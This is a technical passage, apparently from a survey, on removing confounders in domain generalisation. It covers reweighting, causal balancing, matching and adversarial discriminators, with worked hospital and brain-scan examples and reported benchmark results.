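The two hospitals supplied 100 diseased and 100 healthy patients, so the labels are already equally common. The wards are also equally common, so each combination of ward and disease would make up a quarter of the data if ward and disease were independent.

| Ward | Disease | Scans | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | Yes | 90 | 0.25 / 0.45 = 0.56 | 50 |
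| Intensive care | No | 10 | 0.25 / 0.05 = 5 | 50 |
| Other | Yes | 10 | 0.25 / 0.05 = 5 | 50 |
| Other | No | 90 | 0.25 / 0.45 = 0.56 | 50 |

The 180 scans where ward and disease agree get a weight of 0.56, and the 20 where they disagree get a weight of 5. With these weights, diseased patients make up half of each ward, as at the third hospital.

Suppose a finding is visible on the scans of 80% of diseased patients and 20% of healthy ones, regardless of ward. In the original data, an intensive-care patient has a 97% chance of disease with the finding and a 69% chance without it. For patients in other wards, the figures are 31% and 3%. The best yes-or-no prediction therefore depends only on the ward, and it is right for 90% of patients at hospitals A and B and 50% at the third hospital. In the weighted data, the chance of disease is 80% with the finding and 20% without it, regardless of ward,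 so the best prediction depends only on the finding and is right for 80% of patients at all three hospitals. Balancing thus lowers accuracy by ten percentage points at A and B and raises it by thirty at the third hospital. It would also lower accuracy at a new hospital where the ward predicted disease as well as it does at A and B.

It also uses up data. A standard measure of how much information weighted examples carry is the effective sample size:

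$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{200^2}{180\times 0.556^2+20\times 5^2}\approx 72$$

The 200 weighted scans carry about as much information as 72 equally weighted ones, because half the total weight rests on 20 patients. (Discarding scans until all four groups had ten would leave 40.) When both wards and both labels are equally common and ward and disease agree for a share $a$ of the patients, the formula reduces to $4a(1-a)n$. At 99% agreement, 200 scans are equivalent to about 8. At 100%, no weights exist because the data contain no healthy intensive-care patients. Treatment researchers use the term "overlap" for the requirement that every combination can occur. The early COVID-19 collections violated it because some combinations of scan source and label were missing.

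Balancing on the hospital instead requires a weight of 0.68 for A's diseased and B's healthy patients and 1.92 for the rest. The two choices have different effects:

| Weights | Diseased at A / at B | Diseased in intensive care / elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% / 26% | 90% / 10% |
| Balanced on ward | 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% |
| Balanced on hospital | 50% / 50% | 83% / 17% |

Balancing on the ward also removes the link between hospital and disease, because in this example the hospital affects the disease only through the ward. Balancing on the hospital leaves the ward almost as predictive as before. It equalises the disease rates across hospitals, so marginal invariance no longer reduces accuracy, but a network could satisfy it on these weighted scans and still rely on the ward. This difference depends on the causal graph. If hospital A's labelling software also counted "possible pneumonia"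 as positive, balancing on the ward would not remove that link between hospital and label.

### Balancing every feature against every other

All this requires somebody to have named the confounder. Kuang and colleagues wanted predictions that stay reliable in unknown environments when the developer has a single training set and doesn't know which features to trust. Their solution is to treat every feature in turn as if it were the treatment. With binary features $x_1,\dots,x_p$, they look for one set of weights that makes the other features look the same, on average, whether or not feature $j$ is present:

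$$\min_{w}\;\sum_{j=1}^{p}\Big\|\operatorname{mean}_w(x_{-j}\mid x_j=1)-\operatorname{mean}_w(x_{-j}\mid x_j=0)\Big\|^2$$

Here $x_{-j}$ is the list of all features except $j$. A logistic regression is trained on the weighted data while the weights are still being adjusted. With unlimited data, weighting each example by $1/P(x)$ makes all combinations of features equally common, so the features become independent and the sum falls to zero.

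Kuang and colleagues assume that some features are stable, meaning that they have the same relationship with the label everywhere, and that the remaining features don't help predict the label once the stable ones are known. They also assume no unobserved confounders. Under these assumptions, only the stable features still correlate with the label after weighting. The overlap condition is hard to meet, because 20 binary features have more than a million combinations and every one has to occur. Kuang and colleagues acknowledge this and compress the features with a neural network to make overlap easier to achieve.

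*Deep Stable Learning for Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to images with a method called StableNet. Features in an image network can depend on each other in ways that a comparison of averages misses, so StableNet passes each feature through several random cosine functions and measures the covariances between the results. Five functions per feature are enough in practice, according to the paper. Training alternates between fitting the network to the weighted images and adjusting the images' weights to bring these covariances closer to zero. Because each batch contains only a few images, StableNet also keeps a running summary of earlier features and weights. It needs no domain labels. Zhang and colleagues decorrelate all the features because they have no way to tell the relevant ones (the dog) from the irrelevant ones (the water behind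 it). They report gains over earlier methods on several image benchmarks.

Neither method would fix the two-hospital example, even in theory. Their weights depend on the features and not on the label, and such weights $w(x)$ cannot change what a given input implies about the label:

$$Q(y\mid x)=\frac{w(x)\,P(x,y)}{\sum_{y'}w(x)\,P(x,y')}=P(y\mid x)$$

After weighting, the finding and the ward would be independent, but an intensive-care patient without the finding would still have a 69% chance of disease, so the best prediction would still depend on the ward. Joint balancing avoids this problem because its weights also depend on the label. In *A Theoretical Analysis on Independence-driven Importance Weighting for Covariate-shift Generalization*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) prove that under ideal conditions, independence-driven weights identify the smallest set of variables that gives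 optimal predictions under covariate shift, where $P(x)$ changes but $P(y\mid x)$ doesn't. This is consistent with the limit described above, because $P(y\mid x)$ changes at the third hospital.

Feature balancing is useful for a different problem, which arises when a model is too simple or has too little data. Such a model may rely on water because water and dogs appear together, even though the dog alone would be enough. Kuang and colleagues note that with a few features and plenty of data, ordinary regression would give stable predictions in their setting.

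### Causal Balancing

Wang, Saxon and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Balancing for Domain Generalization*, balance a confounder-like variable against the label without having a record of it. They assume that the label and a hidden variable $c$ together produce the image,

$$x=f(y,c)+\text{noise},$$

and that $f$ is the same in every domain, while the frequency of each label and the distribution of $c$ within each label can change. In the two-hospital example, $c$ would be the ward. The function must also be invertible, so that without the noise an image would reveal both the label and $c$.

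The first stage estimates $c$. A variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a few hidden variables and then reconstructs the image from them, learns from all the training domains. It also receives the label, so the hidden variables only need to describe what the label leaves out. For each domain $d$ and label, the autoencoder learns a distribution $p(c\mid y,d)$, and Bayes' rule turns this into the propensity score:

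$$p(y\mid c,d)=\frac{p(c\mid y,d)\,p(y\mid d)}{\sum_{y'}p(c\mid y',d)\,p(y'\mid d)}$$

The second stage changes how the classifier's training batches are put together. For each image drawn, the algorithm picks $a$ other labels at random. For each of those labels it adds the image from the same domain whose propensity scores are closest. Any training method can then use the batch. With $m$ labels and exact matches, the chance of a label given $c$ in the new batches is

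$$\hat p(y\mid c,d)=\frac{a+(m-1-a)\,p(y\mid c,d)}{(a+1)(m-1)}$$

If there are ten labels and a colour indicates one of them 90% of the time, matching each image with one from another label reduces this to 46%. Matching it with one from each of the nine other labels reduces it to 10%, which is chance. More matches improve balance in theory but also include more poor matches. In Wang and colleagues' tests, accuracy rose at first with the number of matches per image, $a$, then levelled off and declined slightly.

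Matching has the same effect as weighting, and the same drawback. At hospital A, only two diseased patients are outside intensive care. Matching would pair them with all 18 healthy patients outside intensive care, so each of the two diseased scans would appear about ten times in every pass through the data.

#### The minimax claim

Wang and colleagues prove that the best classifier for the balanced distribution is minimax optimal, meaning its worst loss across all domains is as small as possible. They first show that this classifier does no worse than uniform guessing in any domain if the image's clues to $y$ and its clues to $c$ have independent noise. They then assume that whenever $y$ and $c$ are associated in a domain, the best classifier for that domain does worse than guessing in some other domain, so its worst loss is higher than the balanced classifier's.

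The theorem's conclusion depends mostly on the diversity assumption. This assumption is reasonable if the link between ward and disease could reverse completely, but too pessimistic if hospitals differ only in how strong the link is. The theorem also compares the balanced classifier only with classifiers that are ideal for some other domain in the family.

#### Recovering the hidden variable

The guarantee is worth little if the autoencoder finds the wrong $c$. Wang and colleagues prove that it can recover $c$, up to simple transformations, if it fits the data perfectly and the training domains are sufficiently varied. One of their conditions is that

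$$m\times(\text{number of training domains})>nk$$

where $n$ is the number of hidden variables and $k$ is the number of statistics that describe each one's distribution (two for a normal distribution whose mean and variance both vary). Two diagnoses at two hospitals give $2\times 2=4$, enough for one normally distributed variable. Ten hospitals would give 20, enough for nine. A hidden variable that has to stand for everything in a chest X-ray except the diagnosis would surely need more dimensions than that.

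#### Results on DomainBed

Wang and colleagues tested the method on the seven datasets of DomainBed and chose settings using held-out data from the training domains. They combined balanced batches with ordinary training and with the distribution-matching method CORAL. The table gives average accuracy on the held-out domains.

| Dataset | Ordinary | Ordinary, balanced | CORAL | CORAL, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
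| Colored MNIST | 51.5% | 60.1% | 51.5% | 66.6% |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0% | 97.7% | 98.0% | 97.7% |
| VLCS | 77.5% | 76.1% | 78.8% | 76.4% |
| PACS | 85.5% | 86.1% | 86.2% | 86.7% |
| OfficeHome | 66.5% | 67.1% | 68.7% | 69.6% |
| TerraIncognita | 46.1% | 48.0% | 47.6% | 47.0% |
| DomainNet | 40.9% | 42.6% | 41.5% | 43.9% |
| Average | 66.6% | 68.2% | 67.5% | 69.7% |

Balancing improves the average by 1.6 points with ordinary training and 2.2 with CORAL, but most of the gain comes from Colored MNIST. Over the other six datasets, the gain is 0.5 points with ordinary training and 0.1 with CORAL.

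Even on Colored MNIST, balancing only partly works. In the domain with reversed colours, balanced batches raised the accuracy of ordinary training from 10.0% to 37.6%, which is still worse than guessing, and that of CORAL from 9.9% to 57.2%. In a version with ten digits and ten colours, they raised the accuracy of ordinary training much more, from 14.3% to 69.8%. This may be because ten labels in two domains satisfy the condition for recovering $c$ by a much wider margin than two labels do, although the experiment didn't isolate this as the cause.

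Wang and colleagues explain the pattern across datasets in the same way. They attribute the gains on OfficeHome and DomainNet to the large number of classes (65 and 345). VLCS consists of complicated photographs from four collections, and they attribute the losses there to its small number of classes (five). In Rotated MNIST, all digits in a domain have the same rotation, so rotation is already balanced across labels and matching only adds noise. The explanation fits the theory, but it is hard to test with seven datasets that differ in many other respects.

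### Finding the confounder by predicting the domain

Li, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization*, recover the misleading variable by training an encoder to help a domain discriminator. The encoder turns the image into an estimate $\hat c$, and the discriminator predicts the domain from $\hat c$ and the label. Both networks minimise the same loss, which avoids the instability of adversarial training. In the paper's graph, the domain affects the image only through the label and the misleading variable, so once the label is known, anything in the image that still helps to predict the domain must come from that variable. In Colored MNIST, that variable is colour, which matches the label more often in one training domain than in the other.

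In the second stage, they pair each training image with the image in the same domain that has a different label and the most similar $\hat c$. A red image with label 1, for example, gets a red partner with label 0.

They then do the same to the validation data, which developers use to choose among trained networks. Ordinary validation data from Colored MNIST favours networks that rely on colour, so a developer picks the wrong network even if training has produced a good one. After balancing, colour alone scores 50%. Li and colleagues measured how much each step contributes on the domain with reversed colours:

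| Method | No balancing | Validation balanced | Training and validation balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 10.0% | 30.7% | 69.7% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 10.2% | 40.1% | 67.6% |
| Class-conditional adversarial | 10.2% | 45.9% | 66.4% |

Ordinary training with both kinds of balancing reached an average of 71.2% across the three possible test domains, up from 51.5%. Balanced validation alone accounts for a good part of the improvement, so some of the methods that looked useless in DomainBed had produced better networks than the ones the selection procedure picked. This also shows that a developer can choose better networks without data from the test domain, if $\hat c$ is accurate.

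The method also worked on real photographs of celebrities, where wearing a hat correlated with having no beard in two domains and the correlation reversed in the third. Accuracy in the worst domain rose from 16.8% to 61.0%. On PACS and OfficeHome, where domains differ mainly in visual style, the method scored slightly below ordinary training (84.8% against 85.5%, and 65.7% against 66.5%). Large pretrained image networks showed the opposite pattern, handling changes in style better than changes in correlation. The largest version of CLIP that Li and colleagues tried, with only a new final layer trained, reached 98.4% on PACS but averaged 52.5% on Colored MNIST. Its pretraining had covered many styles, but the new layer still learned from labels that colour predicted best.

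Hospital data pose a problem that these datasets don't. The first network only has to predict the domain, so it can use an easier clue than the confounder if the image contains one. In Zech and colleagues' data, features such as the metal token in the corner identified the hospital almost perfectly. Once $\hat c$ contains such a feature, adding the ward would hardly improve the prediction, so the network need not learn to encode it. Matching patients within a hospital by their tokens would then leave ward and disease as strongly associated as before. The method also fails if the ward has the same frequency and the same relationship with the disease at every hospital, because the ward then contains no information about the domain.

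### A common cause or a common effect

Qin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Spurious Correlation in Domain Generalization*, argue that earlier work drew the wrong causal graph. Most authors draw how the data arose, but they want to draw how a network learns a representation. Suppose the image yields a stable feature $x_s$ and a spurious feature $x_u$. If a hidden common cause links $x_u$ to the label, the effect of $x_s$ on the label is not confounded, and adjusting for $x_u$ could introduce bias. They propose instead that the link is a common effect, the learned representation, which depends on the label and both features. Under this graph, training conditions on the representation and opens a path from $x_s$ to the label through $x_u$, so adjusting for $x_u$ is correct.

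Their evidence for the second graph is that ordinary training fails on Colored MNIST when colour and label are associated in the training data but unrelated in the test data. They say this contradicts the common-cause graph, under which the effect of the stable feature isn't confounded. The inference seems weak, because an ordinary network receives the whole image and will use colour whenever it predicts the label, whichever graph is correct. The warning about adjusting for the wrong variable is still sound.

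One method uses a Fourier transform to split each image into fine detail, assumed to be stable, and broad variations in colour and brightness, assumed to be spurious. It clusters both kinds of features and weights each image by $1/P(\text{stable cluster}\mid\text{spurious cluster})$. A second component trains on images after partly swapping the broad variations between them. The split suits coloured digits, but in a chest X-ray it would treat the outline of an enlarged heart, a broad feature, as spurious and the edge of a breathing tube, a fine one, as stable.

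Adding the method to Causal Balancing raised average accuracy over six DomainBed datasets from 72.3% to 73.4% with ordinary training and from 74.0% to 74.8% with CORAL. With ordinary training, most of the gains on individual datasets are smaller than the reported spread between runs. On Colored MNIST, for instance, accuracy rose from 60.1% to 62.5% (± 2.5 points). On PACS, Qin and colleagues list 85.2% for Causal Balancing and 86.3% with their method added, but Wang and colleagues had reported 86.1% for Causal Balancing, which reduces the gain to 0.2 points.

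### When balancing backfires

Schrouff and colleagues tested which causal graphs balancing works on under the easiest conditions, where the confounder is recorded and the weights are exact. Their first test used handwritten digits with a band of red or blue noise at the top. The noise colour was strongly but spuriously associated with the label, and the label determined the digit. In later versions, they added a second misleading feature or let the label affect the noise colour directly. They also predicted whether readers had found a product review helpful, a task where the text causes the label. The table gives accuracy on test data without the misleading associations, overall and for the worst combination of label and confounder.

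| Task and training data | Accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, not balanced | 71.7% | 38.0% |
| Digits, balanced | 88.0% | 83.6% |
| Digits with a second confounder, balanced on the first | 64.7% | 55.5% |
| Digits whose noise colour also depends on the label, balanced | 67.2% | 0.0% |
| Reviews, only the labels balanced | 55.8% | 9.2% |
| Reviews, label and confounder balanced | 58.3% | 39.9% |

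In the simple case, balancing worked almost completely, and a probe could no longer recover the noise colour from the representation. Balancing failed when there was a second confounder, because making the first confounder independent of the label does not make the second one independent of it.

In the case with a worst-group accuracy of zero, the noise took one colour if the label was positive or the confounder was present, and the other colour if neither was true. Balancing doesn't make this colour useless, because it predicts the label correctly 75% of the time even if label and confounder are independent coin tosses. In the test data, the colour no longer depended on the label. A clinical equivalent would be a tube that doctors insert either because the disease is severe or routinely in intensive care.

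When the label is an effect of the input, balancing can damage a relationship that was fine to begin with. Take 400 cases in which a stable feature and a confounder are each present half the time, independently of each other. The label is positive for 10% of cases with neither, 50% with one and 90% with both. Balancing the confounder against the label gives

$$Q(x_s\mid c)=\sum_y P(x_s\mid c,y)\,P(y)$$

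In the original data, the sum over labels used $P(y\mid c)$ instead of $P(y)$, and the stable feature was present in 50% of cases with or without the confounder. After balancing, it is present in about 40% of cases with the confounder and 60% of those without it. Reweighting by the label created this association because the label is a common effect of the stable feature and the confounder.

This matters most when a developer combines methods. For this graph, Veitch and colleagues recommend a penalty that makes predictions independent of the confounder overall. The penalty lets a network trained on the original data keep all the information in the stable feature. After balancing, however, the stable feature is itself associated with the confounder, so the same penalty removes useful information. On the reviews, Schrouff and colleagues found that a medium to strong penalty alone kept accuracy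 nearly constant as the association varied. When they also balanced the data, medium penalties made accuracy less constant, and accuracy was lower overall.

The digit experiments used a penalty for dependence within each label. It made little difference in the simple case but greatly improved worst-group accuracy when the noise colour depended on the label. With a second confounder, it reduced worst-group accuracy to chance, probably because the network came to rely on that confounder alone.

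They also prove when balancing is enough. First, among examples with the same label, the stable part of the input must be unrelated to the confounder. Second, at each value of the confounder, the rest of the input must be unrelated to the label and the stable part. The two-hospital example meets both conditions because the finding is equally visible in both wards and the hospital matters only through the ward. If diseased patients in intensive care had larger lesions than diseased patients elsewhere, the first condition would fail. Balancing may still help when a condition fails, because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The network must also learn a representation in which the stable features are separable from the others, which balancing can't guarantee.

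Finally, they tried to work backwards from a failure on real photographs. The task was to detect blond hair in pictures of celebrities, where about half the people not labelled male were blond, compared with only 7% of the men. Balancing hair colour against gender raised accuracy on a balanced test set from 79.1% to 83.9%, and worst-group accuracy from 31.4% to 67.4%. Pretraining the network raised worst-group accuracy to 72.6%, but a large gap remained. When they instead trained on the original data with the within-label penalty, worst-group accuracy fell to 14.6%. They read this as a sign of another confounder, as in the digits experiment, although no other labelled attribute correlated strongly with hair colour in the balanced data. Small effects of several attributes may have added up, or the confounder may be unlabelled.

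## Discriminators for confounders that are recorded

Balancing makes the ward less useful to a network, but the representation may still contain it. If the hospitals recorded the ward for each scan, a developer can also train the encoder to make the ward hard for a second network to predict from the representation. Domain-adversarial training works the same way, except that the second network predicts the hospital.

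### The loss terms

A confounder discriminator $k$ outputs a probability for each value of the confounder. Its loss, $L_c$, has the same form as the domain discriminator's, with the confounder in place of the domain. Adding it to domain-adversarial training gives

$$\min_{f,\,g}\;\max_{h,\,k}\;\Big[L_y(f,g)-\lambda L_d(f,h)-\mu L_c(f,k)\Big]$$

The encoder trains against only the confounder discriminator when $\lambda=0$. If both weights are above zero, it has to learn a representation from which the discriminators can't predict the hospital or the ward.

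Several confounders can each have their own discriminator. Liu, Kannan and colleagues (2018) did this in *Bridging the Generalization Gap*, updating the discriminators three times for every update of the label classifier, which helps them adapt as the encoder changes. But separate discriminators can miss information about combinations of confounders. Suppose a feature is "yes" for women in intensive care and for men elsewhere. If sex and ward are unrelated and evenly split, the feature is "yes" for half the women, half the men and half the patients in each ward, so neither discriminator can use it. A single discriminator for the combination of sex and ward could detect it, but would need enough patients in every combination.

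Dinsdale, Jenkinson and Namburete (2021), in *Deep learning-based unlearning of dataset bias for MRI harmonisation and confound removal*, wrote out the full loss for a domain and several confounders. Their main task was to predict a person's age from a brain scan, the domain was the scanner, and the further confounder was sex. In the notation used here, the loss is

$$L=L_y+\alpha L_d+\beta L_d^{\text{conf}}+\sum_j\Big(\gamma_j L_{c_j}+\phi_j L_{c_j}^{\text{conf}}\Big)$$

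$L_d$ and $L_{c_j}$ are the discriminators' own losses. The terms marked "conf" are confusion losses, which are small when the discriminators can't decide between the possible answers. No single update can reduce all the terms, because the discriminators' losses and the confusion losses pull in opposite directions. Each batch therefore goes through three steps:

1. The encoder and the classifier reduce $L_y$.
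2. The encoder stays fixed while the discriminators reduce $L_d$ and $L_{c_j}$.
3. The discriminators stay fixed while the encoder reduces the confusion losses.

The second step has to come before the third so that the encoder is trained against discriminators that can already detect whatever information is left. Dinsdale and colleagues also trained everything without the confusion losses until age prediction had converged. Otherwise, chance-level accuracy might only mean that the discriminator had never learned to recognise the scanner. The extra steps raised the training time per batch from 0.88 to 1.53 seconds.

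The discriminator's position in the network matters too. In a second task, the network divided brain scans into tissue types. It compressed each image to a bottleneck and then expanded it, with shortcuts that carried detail around the bottleneck. With the discriminator attached only to the bottleneck, a probe at the last layer could still identify the scanner with 100% accuracy. Attaching the discriminator to the last layer instead reduced the probe's accuracy to 51%.

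### Reversal, confusion or correlation

Gradient reversal trains the encoder to maximize $L_c$, which is largest when the discriminator is confidently wrong. If the discriminator lags behind, the encoder can therefore swap the signals for the confounder's two values instead of removing them. When Dinsdale and colleagues tried gradient reversal with two scanners, the discriminator's final accuracy was 7.2%, so reversing its answers would have identified the correct scanner 92.8% of the time.

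The confusion loss instead rewards the encoder for making the discriminator undecided. If the confounder has $K$ possible values and $k_v$ is the probability that the discriminator gives to value $v$, the loss is

$$L_c^{\text{conf}}=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{v=1}^{K}\frac{1}{K}\log k_v\big(f(x_i)\big)$$

This loss is smallest when the discriminator gives every value a probability of $1/K$, so swapping the signals doesn't help. If the values aren't equally common, a good discriminator with no information outputs their frequencies instead. Because the loss is convex in the outputs, any variation around those frequencies increases the average loss when the discriminator is the best possible. The encoder therefore still does best by making $z$ independent of the confounder.

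Neither loss suits a confounder measured on a scale, such as age, because both treat the values as unordered categories. Zhao, Adeli and Pohl (2020), in *Training confounder-free deep learning models for medical applications*, introduced CF-Net, whose discriminator outputs a number and tries to make it correlate with the confounder:

$$\min_{f,\,g}\;\max_{k}\;\Big[L_y(f,g)+\lambda\,\mathrm{corr}^2\big(c,\,k(f(x))\big)\Big]$$

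Correlation ignores constant shifts, so the encoder gains nothing by making every predicted age ten years too high. If $k$ could be any function, its best output would be the average confounder at each $z$, and the squared correlation would be

$$\max_k\,\mathrm{corr}^2=\frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[c\mid z]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(c)}$$

The penalty is zero only if the confounder's average value is the same at every $z$. For a confounder with two values, this condition is equivalent to independence from $z$, but for age it is weaker. A feature could separate 50-year-old patients from a group in which half are 30 and half are 70, and the penalty would still be zero.

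Dinsdale and colleagues kept the confusion loss for age by representing each age as a bell curve over one-year bins, so that a prediction close to the true age counts as partly right. When they hid age while predicting sex, the error in recovering age rose from 3.3 to 17.5 years on one dataset and from 4.1 to 22.9 years on the other, while accuracy for sex fell only from 96.3% to 95.9%.

Training may also weaken a signal without removing it. *Implicit Feature Reweighting for Label-Free Graph Generalization* (2026) analyses a confusion loss that shrinks the misleading direction in the representation by a factor $\varepsilon$. A linear classifier then needs a weight $1/\varepsilon$ times as large to use that direction as much as before. If training penalises squared weights with strength $\lambda$, the effective penalty in that direction becomes $\lambda/\varepsilon^2$, so shrinking the direction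 to a tenth of its size makes the penalty a hundred times as large. A probe without such a penalty could still recover the signal. The analysis assumes that the misleading and useful directions are separate, and it is a first-order approximation that may not hold for a deep encoder.

### Strict independence and the 60% ceiling

A perfect disease detector is itself correlated with the ward. At hospitals A and B, it says "yes" for 90% of intensive-care patients and 10% of the others. The objective above doesn't allow this if removal is complete, because the discriminator sees all the patients and can guess the ward from the diagnosis. The error bound for marginal invariance applies to wards as well as hospitals:

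$$e_{\text{intensive care}}+e_{\text{other}}\;\ge\;|0.9-0.1|=0.8$$

Each ward has 100 patients, so average accuracy can't exceed 60%. Hiding the hospital gives a looser limit of 76%.

| Prediction based on | "Yes" in intensive care / elsewhere | Accuracy at A and B | Accuracy at third hospital | Independent of ward overall | Independent of ward within each label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward | 100% / 0% | 90% | 50% | No | No |
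| The finding | 74% / 26% | 80% | 80% | No | Yes |
| Perfect detection | 90% / 10% | 100% | 100% | No | Yes |
| Detection adjusted to hide the ward | 50% / 50% | 60% | 78% | Yes | No |

The finding is the same as in the balancing example, visible in 80% of diseased patients and 20% of healthy ones. The model in the last row reaches the ceiling by missing 40 of the 90 diseased patients in intensive care and classifying 40 of the 90 healthy patients elsewhere as diseased. If it treats similar patients the same way at the third hospital, it does far better there than the ward rule, but it still doesn't use much of what it can detect.

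A representation that is independent of the ward within each label can keep the finding and still detect the disease perfectly. If $p(z\mid y,c)=p(z\mid y)$, any rule based on $z$ also catches the same share of diseased patients in both wards and raises false alarms for the same share of healthy ones. These shares stay the same at a new hospital, however common the disease is in each ward, if patients with a given ward and diagnosis look the same there. Class-conditional invariance across hospitals does not guarantee this.

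A developer can pursue this target with a separate ward discriminator for each label. Alternatively, the developer can train the discriminator only on a subset in which ward and disease are unrelated, while training the classifier on every scan. In the two-hospital example, the discriminator would use only the 40 scans that remain when the four groups are made equal in size. The second option is slightly weaker because differences between wards among diseased patients can cancel out opposite differences among healthy patients. Both options fail if some combination of ward and disease never occurs.

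### CF-Net's results

CF-Net's discriminator is trained only on a selected group of participants. In the first experiment, Zhao and colleagues tried to recognise HIV infection from the brain scans of 122 patients and 223 healthy controls. The patients were older on average (51 years against 45), so age was the confounder. Because HIV speeds up brain ageing, the researchers trained the discriminator only on the controls. If the encoder had to remove information about age from the patients' representations as well, it might discard part of the disease's effect.

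In the second experiment, the label was the sex of 674 adolescents and the confounder was a pubertal development score, which was higher for girls than for boys of the same age. Strictly, the score is partly an effect of sex and not a common cause. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies for the two classes. The baseline is an ordinary network of the same design.

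| Test group | Ordinary | Discriminator trained on everyone | Discriminator trained on one label |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV, all | 71.6% | – | 74.1% |
| HIV, matched for age | 68.4% | – | 74.2% |
| HIV, matched, younger half | 59.7% | – | 69.0% |
| Sex, all | 90.3% | 83.0% | 88.8% |
| Sex, matched for puberty | 87.3% | 83.3% | 88.5% |
| Sex, early puberty | 79.5% | 74.1% | 87.8% |

The benefit was largest for patients whose age pointed to the wrong diagnosis. Among the younger half of the matched group, the ordinary network detected 36% of the people with HIV and CF-Net detected 63%. In the sex experiment, the network did worse with a discriminator trained on everyone than with no discriminator, as one would expect from the ceiling.

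The results also depended on which group was used to train the discriminator. The one-label figures for sex come from training it on boys. Training it on girls gave a balanced accuracy of only 84.3% in the matched group. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to the boys' wider range of scores, but they write that either group would have been suitable in theory, so a developer might not have known which to pick before seeing the results.

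In the third experiment, they estimated age from 12,611 hand X-rays, with sex as the confounder. Since age isn't a category, they trained the discriminator on a resampled group in which boys and girls had matching ages. The average error fell from the ordinary network's 13.8 months to 11.2, but it stayed close to 13.8 without the matching.

CF-Net doesn't enforce independence within every label. In the HIV experiment, it was trained to remove age information from the representation only for controls. A newly trained age predictor's estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with true age when it used the ordinary network's representation and 0.12 when it used CF-Net's, but this check also covered only controls. All three experiments tested on held-out people from the collections used in training. The results on matched groups therefore show what happens when the confounder no longer predicts the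 label, but not how well the network performs on data from a new hospital.

### Sex and scanner in brain scans

Dinsdale and colleagues found similar evidence about which variable a representation should be made invariant to by changing how sex was related to the other variables. They trained on UK Biobank and OASIS, two collections of brain scans from different scanners, and tested on held-out people from both. When sex was roughly unrelated to age and scanner, training the representation to hide sex reduced a classifier's accuracy for sex from 96% to 54% without significantly affecting age prediction. When 80% of one dataset was male and 80% of the other was female, hiding sex again made little difference to the errors in predicted age.

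They then made 80% of the younger half female and 80% of the older half male. The table gives the average error in predicted age.

| Training | Error, UK Biobank | Error, OASIS | Accuracy for scanner | Accuracy for sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.45 years | 4.85 years | 100% | 95% |
| Hiding scanner and sex, sex discriminator sees everyone | 5.25 years | 5.62 years | 100% | 65% |
| Hiding scanner and sex, sex discriminator sees a balanced subset | 3.53 years | 4.53 years | 52% | 54% |

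In the second row, training broke down after about five epochs (passes through the data). The target was demanding because, by the bound, if $z$ were fully independent of sex, a prediction of whether someone belonged to the older half could be right for at most 70% of people, averaged over the sexes. With the balanced subset, training was stable and removed nearly all the information, but accuracy improved little, with error rising slightly on one dataset and falling by about four months on the other.

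A strict target isn't always so harmful. In another experiment, the scanner was associated with age because the two datasets overlapped in age by only ten years. Ordinary training gave errors of 9.7 and 13.6 years on test sets that covered the whole age range. Hiding the scanner across all subjects reduced the errors to 4.2 and 4.3 years, and applying the scanner discriminator only to subjects in the overlap reduced them to 3.9 and 4.0. One likely reason the strict target did less harm here is that sex and age both alter brain anatomy, while much of a scanner's trace is unrelated to anatomy. Removal was also incomplete when the discriminator was applied to everyone, since a classifier could still identify the scanner 56% of the time.

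### Simpler corrections and several confounders

Liu and colleagues tested a discriminator on sex, a confounder that was easy to locate. They wanted to detect cancer from DNA fragments in the blood of 734 people, 520 of whom had cancer. They selected training data in which most cancer patients were women and most healthy people were men. On more balanced test data from the same collection, a small neural network had an AUC of 0.61, and adding a sex discriminator with gradient reversal raised this to 0.78. But a logistic regression reached 0.91 after they subtracted the direction in the data that varied most with sex, and leaving out the sex chromosomes gave an AUC of 0.92.

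The methods ranked in the same order with a technical confounder, a bias in how often the sequencing machine reads certain DNA fragments. The discriminator raised the AUC from 0.82 to 0.86, and the linear correction raised it from 0.82 to 0.93. The methods used different classifiers, so the gap isn't due to the correction alone. Still, the results give no reason to prefer adversarial training when the confounder's trace is linear and a developer knows where to find it.

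Cavinato, Massi and colleagues (2023), in *Dual adversarial deconfounding autoencoder for joint batch-effects removal*, used two discriminators at once, for the medical centre and the scanner. They had 45 measurements for each of 2,134 tumours from 206 patients with Hodgkin lymphoma, treated at two centres. An autoencoder compressed the measurements and reconstructed them, while the discriminators tried to identify the centre and the scanner from the compressed version:

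$$\text{reconstruction error}-\lambda_1 L_{\text{centre}}-\lambda_2 L_{\text{scanner}}$$

The loss doesn't include the patient's outcome, so information about the disease is protected only because the model has to reconstruct the measurements. A logistic regression identified the centre with 86% accuracy from the raw measurements and 63% from the compressed ones. Always guessing the larger centre would also be 63% accurate, since 63% of the tumours came from there. Accuracy for the scanner fell from 86% to 33%. But ComBat, a standard statistical correction that aligns the mean and variance of each batch, removed just as much of this information.

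The compressed measurements predicted the response to chemotherapy better than the raw ones did. They also outperformed ComBat and its variants when the model used how much a patient's tumours differed. When it used only the average tumour, most of the differences from ComBat weren't significant on test data. Cavinato and colleagues ran the comparison on 20 random splits of the same patients, only 38 of whom had relapsed, and had no third centre to test on.

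The most negative result comes from *A Penalty Approach for Normalizing Feature Distributions to Build Confounder-Free Models* (Vento, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which all three developers of CF-Net co-wrote. The study used 1,262 brain scans from three studies to predict HIV infection and cognitive impairment, which together define four groups. The confounders were age, sex and study site. The adversarial baseline used CF-Net's correlation loss for all three confounders, and the table compares it with an uncorrected model in cross-validation on the same sites.

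| Batch size | Age correlation, no correction | Age correlation, adversarial | Accuracy, no correction | Accuracy, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.431 | 0.408 | 48.8% | 26.5% |
| 80 | 0.461 | 0.385 | 49.7% | 25.8% |
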